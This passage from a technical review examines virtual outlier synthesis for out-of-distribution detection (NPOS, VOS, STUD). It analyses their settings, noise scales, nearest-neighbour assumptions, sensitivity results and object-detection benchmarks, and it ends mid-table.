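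| Setting | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored features per class | 600 | 1,000 |
| Neighbour used for distance (k) | 300 | 400 |
| Boundary samples per class (m) | 200 | 300 |
| Variance of the noise (σ²) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First epoch with outliers, out of 500 | 200 | 200 |

On the CIFAR datasets, a third of each class counts as boundary samples, far more than the 5% in the derivation. There, k is also half the queue size, so the k-NN distance is not very local and is roughly the median distance to the rest of the class.

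It is unclear how many outliers NPOS generates. The description of the sampler implies one per boundary sample, or 300 per class on ImageNet-100. But Tao and colleagues gave VOS six outliers per class in their comparison and say that this matches NPOS.

The training time fits the smaller number better. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-100 took 30.8 minutes with NPOS and 30.0 with VOS. With 100 classes, 300 boundary samples per class and 1,000 candidates around each sample, NPOS would draw 30 million candidates at every step. In 512 dimensions, these would take up about 61 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. An extra 0.8 minutes over the whole run seems too little time to draw that many, so the actual runs probably drew far fewer.

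### Sensitivity tests on ImageNet-100

Tao and colleagues tested the settings by fine-tuning CLIP for 20 epochs. The number of candidates per boundary sample had a large effect:

| p | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 19.26 | 10.75 | 5.76 | 8.72 | 10.59 |
| AUROC (%) | 96.25 | 97.96 | 98.74 | 98.28 | 98.12 |

The paper says only that a reasonably large p helps provide useful candidates. But in CLIP's 512 dimensions, the farthest of 1,400 candidates is less than 1% farther from its boundary sample than the farthest of 600. Such a small difference is unlikely to cut FPR95 from 19.26% to 5.76% and then raise it again. Either the results vary a lot between runs, or p affects something else in the code, such as the number of outliers.

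The number of boundary samples mattered less:

| m | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 10.63 | 9.94 | 8.52 | 7.41 | 6.12 | 8.77 | 7.43 |
| AUROC (%) | 98.14 | 98.21 | 98.34 | 98.49 | 98.70 | 98.15 | 98.51 |

Tao and colleagues describe NPOS as insensitive to m, to the queue size, to k between 100 and 500, and to moderate changes in σ². For m, this is fair for AUROC, which varies by less than 0.6 points, but harder to defend for FPR95, whose worst value is 1.7 times its best. As the queue size varied from 1,000 to 3,000 features per class, FPR95 ranged from 5.76% to 8.75% with no clear trend.

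Five repeated runs gave a mean FPR95 of 7.43% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the headline result of 5.76% is about two standard deviations better than the mean. The same 5.76% is also the best result in the tests of p, queue size, temperature and starting epoch, so those tests must have used the same OOD datasets as the main comparison. If the tests guided the choice of settings, the headline figure is too optimistic, and 7.43% is a better estimate.

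The repeated runs also affect the comparison between class-conditional and class-agnostic sampling. Measuring k-NN distances across all classes instead of within each one gave an FPR95 of 7.99%, against 5.76% for the standard version, and was worse on all four OOD datasets. Tao and colleagues still call the two similar, which is true if the 7.99% is compared with the five-run average instead of the 5.76%.

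The starting epoch made the largest difference:

| First epoch with outliers | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 (%) | 9.36 | 5.79 | 5.76 | 16.21 | 32.68 |
| AUROC (%) | 98.03 | 98.61 | 98.74 | 97.34 | 94.62 |

The run lasts only 20 epochs, so the last column is effectively training without outliers. Its FPR95 is worse than the 24.72% that CLIP achieved with the same kind of score before fine-tuning. Training with the prototype loss therefore improved detection here only when outliers were added. Adding outliers late also hurt detection more than it did in VOS, where a short final phase with outliers worked nearly as well as a longer one.

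Huang and colleagues found their class-incremental version much less sensitive to σ. Varying σ from 0.1 to 2 kept accuracy between 75.57% and 75.61%, while the same model without outliers reached 73.34%, so in this setting having outliers mattered far more than how widely they were scattered. They used p = 600, the worst value in Tao and colleagues' test. But Huang and colleagues' outliers train only the classification layer, and they measured accuracy on known classes, not OOD detection.

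## What nearest-neighbour sampling assumes and where it fails

Tao and colleagues say that NPOS makes no assumption about how ID features are distributed. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (2024) repeats this as a reason to use nearest neighbours in its own sampler. The claim is true in the narrow sense that NPOS does not fit a named distribution such as a Gaussian. But the positions of the outliers depend on which neighbour the method measures distance to, how many features count as boundary samples and how much noise it adds. The published settings suit some class shapes much better than others.

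### The 300th neighbour out of 600

With k = 300 and 600 stored features per class, as on the CIFAR datasets, the k-NN distance is roughly the median distance to the rest of the class. A closely related average shows what such a distance responds to. For any point z and a class of n features with mean μ,

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖z − zᵢ‖² = ‖z − μ‖² + V

where V is the total variance of the class, which is the same for every z. The mean squared distance to a class therefore ranks points purely by how far they are from its mean, whatever shape the class has. The median doesn't obey this identity exactly, but in a single compact cluster it behaves much the same way.

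With these settings, NPOS ranks features roughly as a round Gaussian would. In one respect this is a stronger assumption than VOS makes, because the covariance matrix in VOS can describe an elongated class. If a class is much longer than it is wide, features at the two ends have the largest distances, so NPOS tends to miss the edges along the sides.

A class with two separate clusters causes more trouble. Suppose its 600 features lie on a line, with 400 between −1 and 1 and 200 between 9.5 and 10.5. Features within each cluster are spaced 0.005 apart, so the clusters are equally dense.

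| Position | What is there | Distance to 10th neighbour | Distance to 300th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Centre of the larger cluster | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Edge of the larger cluster | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Empty gap | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | Centre of the smaller cluster | 0.03 | 9.5 |
| 10.5 | Edge of the smaller cluster | 0.05 | 10.0 |

The distance to the 10th neighbour is small inside both clusters, doubles at their edges and is far larger in the gap. But the 300th neighbour of a feature in the smaller cluster is always in the larger one, so by this measure even the centre of the smaller cluster is more isolated than the gap. With 200 boundary samples per class, as in the CIFAR settings, NPOS would select every feature in the smaller cluster and none at the edge of the larger one. When filtering candidates, it would then rank one inside the smaller cluster above one in the gap.

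The same thing happens to any well-separated group of 300 features or fewer, and a class of 600 features can contain at most one larger group. So k = 300 is a sensible density measure only when most of the class forms a single group.

Tao and colleagues found that k hardly matters between 100 and 500, but this doesn't establish whether real classes each form one round cluster. If they do, every k gives nearly the same ranking, which would explain the result. But the test used CLIP features, apparently with 1,500 stored per class, so k ranged from a fifteenth to a third of the class. It didn't include a truly local distance or one as broad as the CIFAR setting.

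There is also some evidence that a large k can work well. The nearest-neighbour detector that preceded NPOS did best with k = 1,000 on ImageNet, where each class has only about 1,300 training images. But that detector distinguishes unfamiliar images from all the classes together, which is easier than finding the edge of one class.

### A third of the class as boundary samples

The CIFAR settings treat a third of each class as boundary samples, but in a high-dimensional cluster these are hardly farther from the class mean than the rest. If a class were a round Gaussian in the 512 dimensions of the CIFAR-10 network's features, a typical feature would be 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the outermost third would begin at about 22.9. The same concentration in a thin shell limits VOS. Real features usually vary mainly in fewer directions, which makes the boundary samples more distinct.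 With ten directions, the outermost third would begin about 9% beyond the typical distance instead of 1%.

Huang and colleagues found that too many boundary samples can reduce accuracy in class-incremental learning. Accuracy was about 75.6% with 5 to 10 boundary samples per class, but 74.6% with 12.5 and 74.5% with 15. The drop cancels about half of the improvement from outliers. Keeping 200 outliers per class instead of 180 also lowered accuracy by a point. Both drops are about twice the standard deviation between runs, so they are probably real, though it is odd that accuracy stayed flat up to a certain number and then fell suddenly. Tao and colleagues saw no comparable drop with up to 400 boundary samples per class.

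### How far the noise moves a feature

If the noise added to a boundary sample has variance s in each of d coordinates, its squared length averages s·d, so its length is about √(sd). With s = 0.1 and d = 512, this is about 7.2. A scaled feature has length 1, so the noise is about seven times as long as the feature it is meant to change slightly.

In 512 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine between an outlier and its boundary sample is therefore about 1/√(1 + 51.2), or 0.14, which is an angle of 82°. CIDER's prototypes for CIFAR-10 were about 88° apart, so the angle between an outlier made this way and its own class is almost as large as the angle between two classes.

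This calculation depends on two unclear details. The first is whether 0.1 is a variance. Tao and colleagues list it as σ², but the notation is easy to confuse. For the same sampler, Huang and colleagues write the covariance as σ²I in their text and σI in their pseudocode. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the noise has length 2.3 and the cosine is 0.40, which corresponds to an angle of 66°.

The other detail is whether the noise is added to the scaled feature. Tao and colleagues' equation uses the unscaled one. However, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, use the scaled feature in their description of the same sampler, and three of them are also authors of NPOS. Du's thesis does the same. The difference is large:

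| Length of the feature | Cosine if 0.1 is the variance | Cosine if 0.1 is the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (scaled) | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

So the outliers could be anywhere from almost perpendicular to almost parallel to their boundary samples, and the published description does not show which.

*Dream the Impossible* describes a version called Dream-OOD, which feeds the outliers to the image generator Stable Diffusion in place of the embedding of a class name. According to a footnote, the implementation multiplies each outlier by the length of the original embedding to preserve the embedding's magnitude. This works only if the outlier already has a length of about 1. Noise with a variance of 0.1 in each of the embedding's 768 dimensions would have a length of about 8.8, so Dream-OOD presumably uses much less noise or rescales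 the outlier first.

If NPOS does add noise with a variance of 0.1 to scaled features, its last step hardly depends on the neighbours. The squared distance from a candidate z + n to a stored feature zᵢ is

‖n‖² + 2n·(z − zᵢ) + ‖z − zᵢ‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate around z. The first varies across candidates with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The middle term, the only one that depends on the direction of the noise, has a standard deviation of about 0.3 if z and zᵢ have a cosine of 0.9. The candidate with the largest k-NN distance is therefore usually the one with the longest noise vector, regardless of where the stored features lie.

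### Why too much noise hurts

Tao and colleagues tried five variances and found that detection got worse when the variance was very large. They attribute this to outliers overlapping with ID data. The lengths and angles, again for scaled 512-dimensional features, suggest otherwise:

| Variance | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise | 2.3 | 7.2 | 16 | 23 | 72 |
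| Angle from the boundary sample | 66° | 82° | 86° | 87° | 89° |

In 512 dimensions, noise with a variance of 10 puts the outliers about 72 units away from features that all lie on a sphere of radius 1, so the chance of overlap is negligible. Overlap would be a realistic risk only if the features were unscaled and spread over tens of units. The overlap explanation would make sense in two dimensions, where a wide Gaussian centred on the edge of a class scatters many points back into the class.

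A more likely explanation is that distant outliers are too easy to separate from ID features. The uncertainty head can do it by length alone, without learning which directions are unfamiliar. This also fits the finding that moderate changes in the variance make little difference, because the outliers are nearly perpendicular to their boundary samples at every setting from 0.1 to 1. To turn a scaled feature by only 30°, the variance would have to be about 0.00065, fifteen times smaller than the lowest value tested.

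The noise variance also sets the width of the kernel density estimate in the rejection-sampling argument. A footnote in *Dream the Impossible* makes the standard point that a kernel's width matters but its exact shape doesn't. For scaled features, a variance of 0.1 makes the kernel far too wide. Nearly every point drawn from the estimated distribution lies about 7 units from all the training features, where the estimated density is more than 10¹⁰⁰ times lower than at a real feature. A contour that excludes the least dense 5% of such points would be far from the edge of the real data.

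### Nearest neighbours in many dimensions

Even with a local k and less noise, distances are less informative in high-dimensional spaces. In a round Gaussian cloud, the standard deviation of the distances between pairs of points is 52% of their mean in two dimensions, 23% in ten and 3% in 512. With this effect, known as distance concentration, a point's nearest neighbours are hardly nearer than other points, so small errors can change the ranking.

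How badly high dimensionality affects NPOS depends on the features. A trained network's features often vary mainly in a few directions, so the distances between them remain fairly informative. But the noise added to generate candidates spreads equally over all the dimensions, so the candidates are fully affected.

A second effect is hubness, in which some points are near neighbours of very many others and some are near neighbours of hardly any. A point slightly closer to the centre of the cloud is slightly closer to almost every other point, and when all distances are similar, this small difference greatly increases the number of points that have it as a near neighbour. In the 512-dimensional cloud, a typical point has 1% of the others within a certain radius. Within the same radius, a point 3% closer to the centre has about 4%, and a point 3% farther out has only 0.2%.

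k-NN distance can behave like distance from the centre when k is large, but also when a cluster is round and high-dimensional. In such a cluster, the distance from a feature to even a fairly near neighbour depends strongly on how central the feature is. The k-NN ranking is still correct there, but a fitted Gaussian would capture most of the same information.

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows plots of CIFAR-10 features in which NPOS outliers bunch together and some VOS outliers fall inside ID clusters. The NPOS outliers could bunch together because most of the boundary samples came from a few isolated groups, or because the noise vectors were so long that outliers from different classes ended up in the same distant region. We can't tell which from the plots, because they use t-SNE, which distorts distances.

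### Rare and mislabelled training images

NPOS treats rare and mislabelled images in the same way as features at the edge of a class, because all of them are isolated.

Suppose 5% of the images in a class belong to an unusual group, such as aircraft photographed from directly below, and their features form a separate cluster. The queue would hold about 30 of them. With k = 300, each one's k-th nearest neighbour lies in the main cluster, so all 30 are likely to become boundary samples. They would then make up 15% of the 200 boundary samples, three times their share of the class.

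Whether this does harm depends on the size of the noise. Outliers seven units away are unlikely to make the head classify the unusual group as unknown. But if the noise is small enough for the outliers to trace the edge of the data, they surround the group closely, and the head may learn to classify that whole region as unknown. Reducing the noise without also reducing k could therefore make the head more likely to classify rare images as unknown.

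Indirect evidence suggests that atypical training features cause problems. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) argues that outlying features in the training data distort the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis detectors use. The earlier work on feature banks found that extreme features also harm distance-based detectors. The evidence is indirect because both results concern detection by distance to ID features, not training a network with outliers around those features.

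Tao and colleagues tested NPOS on unusual images of known classes. On ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, accuracy was 12.16% for a network trained with outliers and 13.92% without them. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings, the figures were 17.94% and 18.83%. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, NPOS was slightly better, at 29.50% against 28.98%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

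*Dream the Impossible* reports a less favourable comparison, in which NPOS classifies 85.37% of ordinary ImageNet-100 images correctly and a standard classifier 87.64%. However, NPOS also uses a different classification loss, so the outliers may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

Accuracy also records only which class the network chooses, not whether the detector would reject the image. FPR95 can miss these rejections too, because its threshold allows the detector to reject 5% of ID images, so a group that makes up 3% of the data could have all its images rejected without affecting the result. The clearest test would be to measure the rejection rate separately for each subgroup, which Tao and colleagues did not do.

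### Outliers among the training data

Huang and colleagues explain how NPOS outliers that land among the training features can distort training. They train the classification layer to give ID features an energy below −24 and outliers an energy above −3, and penalise any shortfall. An outlier with an energy of −4 falls short by 1, while one that looks like an ID feature, with an energy of −24, falls short by 21. With a squared loss, the second outlier has 21 times as much influence on the weights, so a few misplaced outliers could dominate training.

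They address this with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for larger ones. With their setting, an outlier's influence stops growing once its shortfall reaches 1, so both outliers in the example have the same influence. Misplaced outliers still push the classifier in the wrong direction, but no harder than the others.

Accuracy was 75.61% with the Huber loss and 73.75% with the squared loss, compared with 73.34% without outliers, so the squared loss removed more than four-fifths of the gain from outliers. Misplaced outliers may not fully explain this drop, because the same loss also applies to ID features. With 20 classes per task, the target energy of −24 requires a top logit of at least 21. An ordinary training image with a top logit of 10 would miss the target by at least 11, and the squared loss would magnify that error too.

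Huang and colleagues don't count the misplaced outliers, so their number is also uncertain. An outlier can have an energy typical of training data without being close to any training feature. The energy depends on at most 20 directions in the 768-dimensional feature space, and most of the noise lies in the others. Huang and colleagues usually set σ = 1, and the noise then typically changes a logit by about the length of that class's weight vector. If those vectors are not long, many outliers will have nearly the same energy as the boundary sample they came from. Outliers with typical energies would then be common, and measuring distances more accurately would not remove them.

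### The defence from tight clusters

The best defence of NPOS is that its training loss makes precise density estimates unnecessary. *Dream the Impossible* uses a similar loss and shows that it pushes each class's features towards the von Mises–Fisher distribution described earlier. Du and colleagues argue that such compact features make outliers easier to sample. If every class lies within about 20° of its prototype and the prototypes are nearly perpendicular, most of the sphere is empty, so a rough density estimate is enough to place the outliers.

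Several of the problems above are less serious under these conditions. A large k ranks the features of a round cluster correctly and is less affected by small groups of odd images. For example, a dozen mislabelled photographs with similar features would look like a dense part of the class at k = 5, but their distances to the 300th neighbour would show that they are far from the rest. Even the long noise would do little harm, since an outlier 82° from its boundary sample is unlikely to fall inside any class.

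But this defence brings back the distributional assumption. NPOS relies on its loss to make each class form a round cluster, whereas VOS relies on ordinary training to produce roughly Gaussian features. Training explicitly for the right shape is safer, but the loss acts only on training images, and a class with several distinct appearances may not form a single cluster. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) raises another objection to this kind of feature space, using a toy example to argue that Dream-OOD's scaled, separate clusters greatly limit the outliers it can generate.

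If the classes are so compact that almost any point outside them can serve as a virtual outlier, the sampler may not need nearest neighbours. Random directions far from every prototype might work about as well.

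## Object detection in images and video

An image classifier gives one answer for a whole picture, but a street photograph can show a car, a pedestrian and a moose at once. A single OOD score doesn't suit a picture that mixes familiar and unfamiliar objects. An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class, so an OOD method for detection needs a separate feature and score for each box.

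### Where VOS fits in a detector

Du and colleagues built VOS into Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that processes an image in stages:

1. A backbone network, here a ResNet-50, turns the image into a grid of features.
2. A region proposal network suggests boxes that may contain an object.
3. For each suggested box, the detector crops the matching part of the grid and resizes it to a fixed shape.
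4. Two fully connected layers turn the crop into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the feature of that box.
5. The final layers compute the class logits and small corrections to the box's position.
6. The detector drops boxes with low confidence and removes near-duplicates.

During training, VOS feeds its virtual outliers into the final layers alongside the vectors from step 4. The outliers have no position in any image, so they affect the uncertainty loss but not the loss for box positions. At test time, VOS scores each box that remains after step 6.

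Suppose the threshold corresponds to an energy of −5, and the detector draws one box around a car, with energy −9, and another around a moose, with energy −3. The car keeps its label and the moose becomes "unknown". If the detector draws no box around a fallen branch in the road, the branch gets no score.

A detector can therefore fail on an unknown object by assigning it a known class or by missing it. Ordinary training encourages the second failure because it treats everything without a label as background. VOS addresses only the first. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that virtual outliers train the detector to classify boxes, not to decide whether to propose them. Du and colleagues accept this limit. Their stated goal is for any box the detector draws to contain a familiar object.

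### Results on still images

Du and colleagues trained detectors on PASCAL VOC and BDD-100k and took OOD images from COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs. They checked the OOD images by hand to exclude any that contained objects from the training classes. This left 930 COCO images for the VOC detector, 1,880 for the BDD-100k detector, and 1,761 OpenImages photographs for each detector.

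The table compares VOS with energy alone and with CSI, a method that adds contrastive learning on rotated images. The VOS figures are averages over three runs.

| Training data | Method | FPR95 (%), COCO | FPR95 (%), OpenImages | AUROC (%), COCO | AUROC (%), OpenImages | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Energy | 56.89 | 58.69 | 83.69 | 82.98 | 48.7 |
| PASCAL VOC | CSI | 59.91 | 57.41 | 81.83 | 82.95 | 48.1 |
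| PASCAL VOC | VOS | 47.53 | 51.33 | 88.70 | 85.23 | 48.9 |
| BDD-100k | Energy | 60.06 | 54.97 | 77.48 | 79.60 | 31.2 |
| BDD-100k | CSI | 47.10 | 37.06 | 84.09 | 87.99 | 30.6 |
| BDD-100k | VOS | 44.27 | 35.54 | 86.87 | 88.52 | 31.3 |

VOS clearly outperforms the other methods when trained on PASCAL VOC. With COCO as the source of outliers, its FPR95 is more than nine points lower than the best competitor's, a gap about three times the standard deviation between VOS's own runs. When trained on BDD-100k, VOS is far better than energy alone, but it leads CSI by only 2.8 points on COCO and 1.5 on OpenImages, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.7. VOS leaves accuracy on known objects essentially unchanged, whereas CSI lowers mAP by about half a point.

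Other researchers have reproduced the detection figures. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) ran the published VOS detectors and got FPR95s of 46.35% and 54.44% on PASCAL VOC and 45.88% and 37.00% on BDD-100k. Because they used the original networks, their results confirm the evaluation but not the training.

However, FPR95 can overstate the benefit of VOS, because it is a share of the boxes that a detector draws, and VOS changes the number of boxes. In an appendix, Du and colleagues report that the BDD-100k detector draws 25% more boxes on OOD images with VOS than without it, and rejects 63% more. If the plain detector draws 100 boxes on COCO images and has an FPR95 of 60%, the energy score accepts 60 of them as familiar. With VOS, the detector draws about 125 boxes and accepts 44% of them, or about 55. The share of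 wrong acceptances falls by about a quarter, but their number falls by only about 8%. The extra boxes are useful, since some of them mark objects that the plain detector missed. But most of the drop in FPR95 would then come from rejecting new boxes rather than from correcting the plain detector's mistakes.

### STUD: outliers from video

A street video already contains many unknown objects, such as billboards, street lights and trees, which nobody has labelled. An overlapping group of researchers, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, use these objects to build outliers. Their method, Spatial-Temporal Unknown Distillation (STUD), takes its name from distillation in chemistry, which separates a mixture. For each known object in a frame, it constructs one outlier:

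1. Pick three other frames at random, each at most nine frames before or after the current one.
2. In each of those frames, rank the proposed boxes by energy and keep those between the 40th and 60th percentiles.
3. Pass the features of the known object and of each candidate through a small encoder, and compute the squared distance sⱼ between the known object and candidate j.
4. Turn the distances into weights and average the candidates' original features hⱼ.

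The weights αⱼ and the outlier o are

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

o = Σⱼ αⱼ hⱼ

The energy filter removes the boxes with the lowest energies, which may contain known objects, and those with the highest, which may contain plain background that is too easy to recognise. Because the filter uses ranks, it always keeps a fifth of the boxes, even in a frame that shows only cars.

Here is the calculation for three candidates with dissimilarities of 1, 2 and 4:

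| Candidate | Feature | Dissimilarity s | exp(s) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| C | (2, 0) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.84 |

The outlier is at (1.80, 0.16), close to C. The exponential makes the result very sensitive to the scale of the dissimilarities. If all three were ten times larger, A and B together would get less than one part in 100 million of the weight, and STUD would effectively copy C. The formula has no temperature to adjust this scale, so whether STUD really averages depends on the distances the small encoder produces.

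### What STUD assumes about the features

STUD relies on the assumption that averages of moderately unfamiliar background objects fall near the boundary between known and unknown. No step checks this, and STUD doesn't estimate a density, either by fitting a Gaussian or by measuring distance to a class's nearest neighbours. The assumption can therefore fail unnoticed. For example, if a class is centred on (0, 0) and two equally dissimilar candidates lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), their average lands on the centre of the class.

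Averaged features should suit a loss that compares energies, because when the logits are linear in the feature, the energy of an average is never lower than the average of the energies. Suppose the detector mistakes a billboard for a truck, with logits (6, 0), and a street light for a pedestrian, with logits (0, 6). Both have an energy of about −6.0. The average of their features has logits (3, 3) and a higher energy, about −3.7, so it looks less familiar to the detector than either object. Gaussian sampling, as noted earlier, has the opposite tendency. The argument is only approximate if STUD averages features from before the fully connected layers, as its convolutional encoder suggests.

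STUD's loss has the same logistic form as the one in VOS, but its uncertainty head is a single learned number that multiplies the energy. Because there is no constant term, the boundary between familiar and unknown objects stays at an energy of zero, whereas in VOS it can move. STUD therefore pushes the logits of its outliers towards an absolute level. With eight classes and equal logits, the energy is positive only when every logit is below about −2.1.

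### Results and settings for STUD

Du and colleagues trained on videos from BDD100K, with eight street classes, and from YouTube-VIS, with 40 classes that are mostly animals and vehicles. The OOD images came from COCO and from nuImages, a collection of driving scenes. The table gives FPR95, with the best competitor in each row:

| Training videos | OOD data | Energy (%) | Best competitor (%) | STUD (%) |
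|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | COCO | 78.36 | 63.06 (Mahalanobis) | 52.18 |
| BDD100K | nuImages | 86.02 | 79.02 (Mahalanobis) | 77.57 |
| YouTube-VIS | COCO | 91.77 | 80.21 (CSI) | 79.82 |
| YouTube-VIS | nuImages | 91.78 | 84.85 (CSI) | 76.93 |

STUD's lead is 10.9 points in the first row and 7.9 in the last, but 1.5 and 0.4 in the other two. On BDD100K with nuImages, the standard deviation between STUD's runs was 3.0 points, so its lead there could easily be due to chance. Its lead in AUROC is more consistent, between 1.7 and 4.8 points in every row. STUD lowers mAP by only 0.3 to 0.5 points and adds only about one hour to a nine-hour training run.

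STUD's large gain on BDD100K with COCO does not hold with a different backbone. When RegNetX-4.0GF replaced ResNet-50, STUD had an FPR95 of 52.51% and CSI had 52.98%. STUD's result hardly changed, but the energy score without outliers improved from 78.36% to 64.79%, so a better backbone can apparently provide much of the improvement that outliers gave the ResNet. On nuImages, a method based on correlations between features had an FPR95 of 63.61%, against 79.75% for STUD, although its AUROC was nine points lower than STUD's.

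Du and colleagues report that VOS with the same RegNet backbone lowered FPR95 on BDD-100k to 36.61% with COCO and 27.24% with OpenImages. They give no result for RegNet without outliers, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to VOS.

STUD's advantage depends on how many frames it uses and where they come from. In its ablation tests, AUROC on COCO was 85.67% with three frames drawn from the nine on either side. Drawing the three from anywhere in the video reduced this to 80.35%, and using one frame instead of three lowered AUROC by 5.24 points. Both results are slightly below CSI's 80.85%. Using many more than three frames also made detection worse.

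Frames taken from all over a video did worst, even though they offer the greatest variety of unknown objects, and variety was the stated reason for using several frames. Du and colleagues suggest that distant frames contain dissimilar scenes and so produce outliers that are too easy. If that is right, similarity to the current scene matters more than variety.

The energy filter has a clear best range for FPR95 and a flatter one for AUROC, here with COCO as OOD data:

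| Boxes kept, by energy rank | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.23 | 82.87 |
| 0–20% | 61.41 | 83.66 |
| 20–40% | 57.73 | 85.43 |
| 40–60% | 52.18 | 85.67 |
| 60–80% | 62.29 | 83.47 |
| 80–100% | 65.86 | 82.46 |

The two middle-low bands are indistinguishable by AUROC, given a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the results support the idea that outliers should be neither obviously familiar nor obviously background.

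Unlike the VOS tests, which used speckled training-class images, these tests used the same OOD data as the main comparison. This is a problem because FPR95 is sensitive to the weight of the uncertainty loss. It was 52.18% at the chosen weight of 0.05, but 59.52% at 0.04 and 57.37% at 0.06. A user who chose the weight without seeing the test data could easily get a lead of four to six points over the Mahalanobis detector instead of eleven.

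The STUD experiments do not include VOS. The published figures can't show which method is better, because the two BDD benchmarks have different classes and images. Energy alone has an FPR95 of 78.36% on one and 60.06% on the other. It is still unknown whether real background objects make better outliers than samples from Gaussian tails.

### What the benchmark counts

The benchmark introduced with VOS became the standard one. It counts every box the detector draws as known if the image is ID and unknown if the image is OOD. The test therefore has no images containing both known and unknown objects, although such images were the reason for scoring boxes separately.

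The rule also leaves out every object without a box. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, counted the OOD images on which a detector drew no boxes at all:

| Training data | OOD data | Plain detector (%) | VOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 35.8 | 32.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 27.4 | 24.1 |
| BDD-100k | COCO | 45.3 | 40.4 |
| BDD-100k | OpenImages | 59.2 | 53.7 |

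In the last row, more than half of the images contribute nothing to FPR95 or AUROC. According to Lee, Park and Kang, the plain PASCAL VOC detector produces 17,155 ID boxes but only 1,216 OOD boxes from COCO. Even if the OOD boxes were all independent, the sampling error in an FPR95 near 50% would be about 1.4 points. Two methods can also draw different boxes on the same images, in which case the benchmark scores them on different test sets.

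The hand-checking also missed some known objects. Montoya and colleagues found two PASCAL VOC classes in the OOD images, with people or parts of people in 106 images and dining tables in 142. These were often missed because the original labels named only the food and cutlery. A detector that correctly labels such a table is penalized if its OOD score accepts the box as in-distribution. The problem is smaller for BDD-100k, where cleaning removed only 7 of 1,880 COCO images and 66 of 1,761 OpenImages images.

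A deeper problem is that the ID and OOD images come from different collections, so a detector can score well by recognising the style of a photograph. Lee, Park and Kang tested their own method for this by scoring boxes that contained no detected object. With PASCAL VOC and OpenImages, these boxes alone gave an AUROC of 73.5%, where 50% is chance. The other three dataset pairings stayed within six points of 50%. They did not run the test on VOS. The most direct evidence that the benchmark accounts for part of VOS's reported gain is an experiment they cite by Simone Caldarella and colleagues (2025), in which the advantage of VOS largely disappeared when known and unknown objects both came from COCO.

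### Near, far and ignored objects

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images from the out-of-distribution (OOD) data and added new images. They sorted the OOD images for PASCAL VOC by how closely they resemble the training classes. A zebra, for example, counts as "near" because it resembles a horse. They call the OOD test images for BDD-100k "farther" because these bear so little resemblance to that dataset's street scenes.

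They also added two measures that use the labelled positions of unknown objects. A predicted box matches an object if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and flags as unknown. The normalised open-set error is the share that it finds but assigns to a known class. The remaining unknown objects count as missed.

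The next table compares the plain detector with VOS, using energy to score both:

| OOD data | FPR95 (%), plain | FPR95 (%), VOS | Open-set error (%), plain | Open-set error (%), VOS | Unknown recall (%), plain | Unknown recall (%), VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, near | 45.5 | 44.6 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 24.8 | 24.6 |
| COCO, far | 56.2 | 44.9 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| OpenImages, near | 57.9 | 60.0 | 18.1 | 22.3 | 15.2 | 12.8 |
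| OpenImages, far | 52.6 | 49.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| COCO, farther | 64.4 | 49.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| OpenImages, farther | 60.3 | 38.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

On the near data, where unknown objects look like familiar ones and a wrong label is most likely, VOS loses its FPR95 advantage over the plain detector, though its AUROC is still about three points higher. It also gives a known label to slightly more unknown objects than the plain detector does, because it draws more boxes and doesn't flag enough of the additional ones as unknown. Its large gains are on the BDD-100k data, where both detectors fail to detect well over 90% of the unknown objects.

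Recall depends on complete labels, so a detector gets no credit for flagging an unknown object that nobody labelled. Recall also treats all objects alike, although a driving system can safely ignore some of them, such as a spoon. The low recall on BDD-100k is therefore less alarming than it looks, but it shows that a low FPR95 is almost no indication of how many unknown objects a detector finds.

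### Scores that overtook VOS

The choice of training data decides which methods rank highest. On PASCAL VOC, VOS had the best AUROC or came close to it among the methods that Montoya and colleagues tried on Faster R-CNN. On their cleaned BDD-100k data, several scores computed on the plain detector did better without any outlier training:

| Method | FPR95 (%), COCO | AUROC (%), COCO | FPR95 (%), OpenImages | AUROC (%), OpenImages |
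|---|---|---|---|---|
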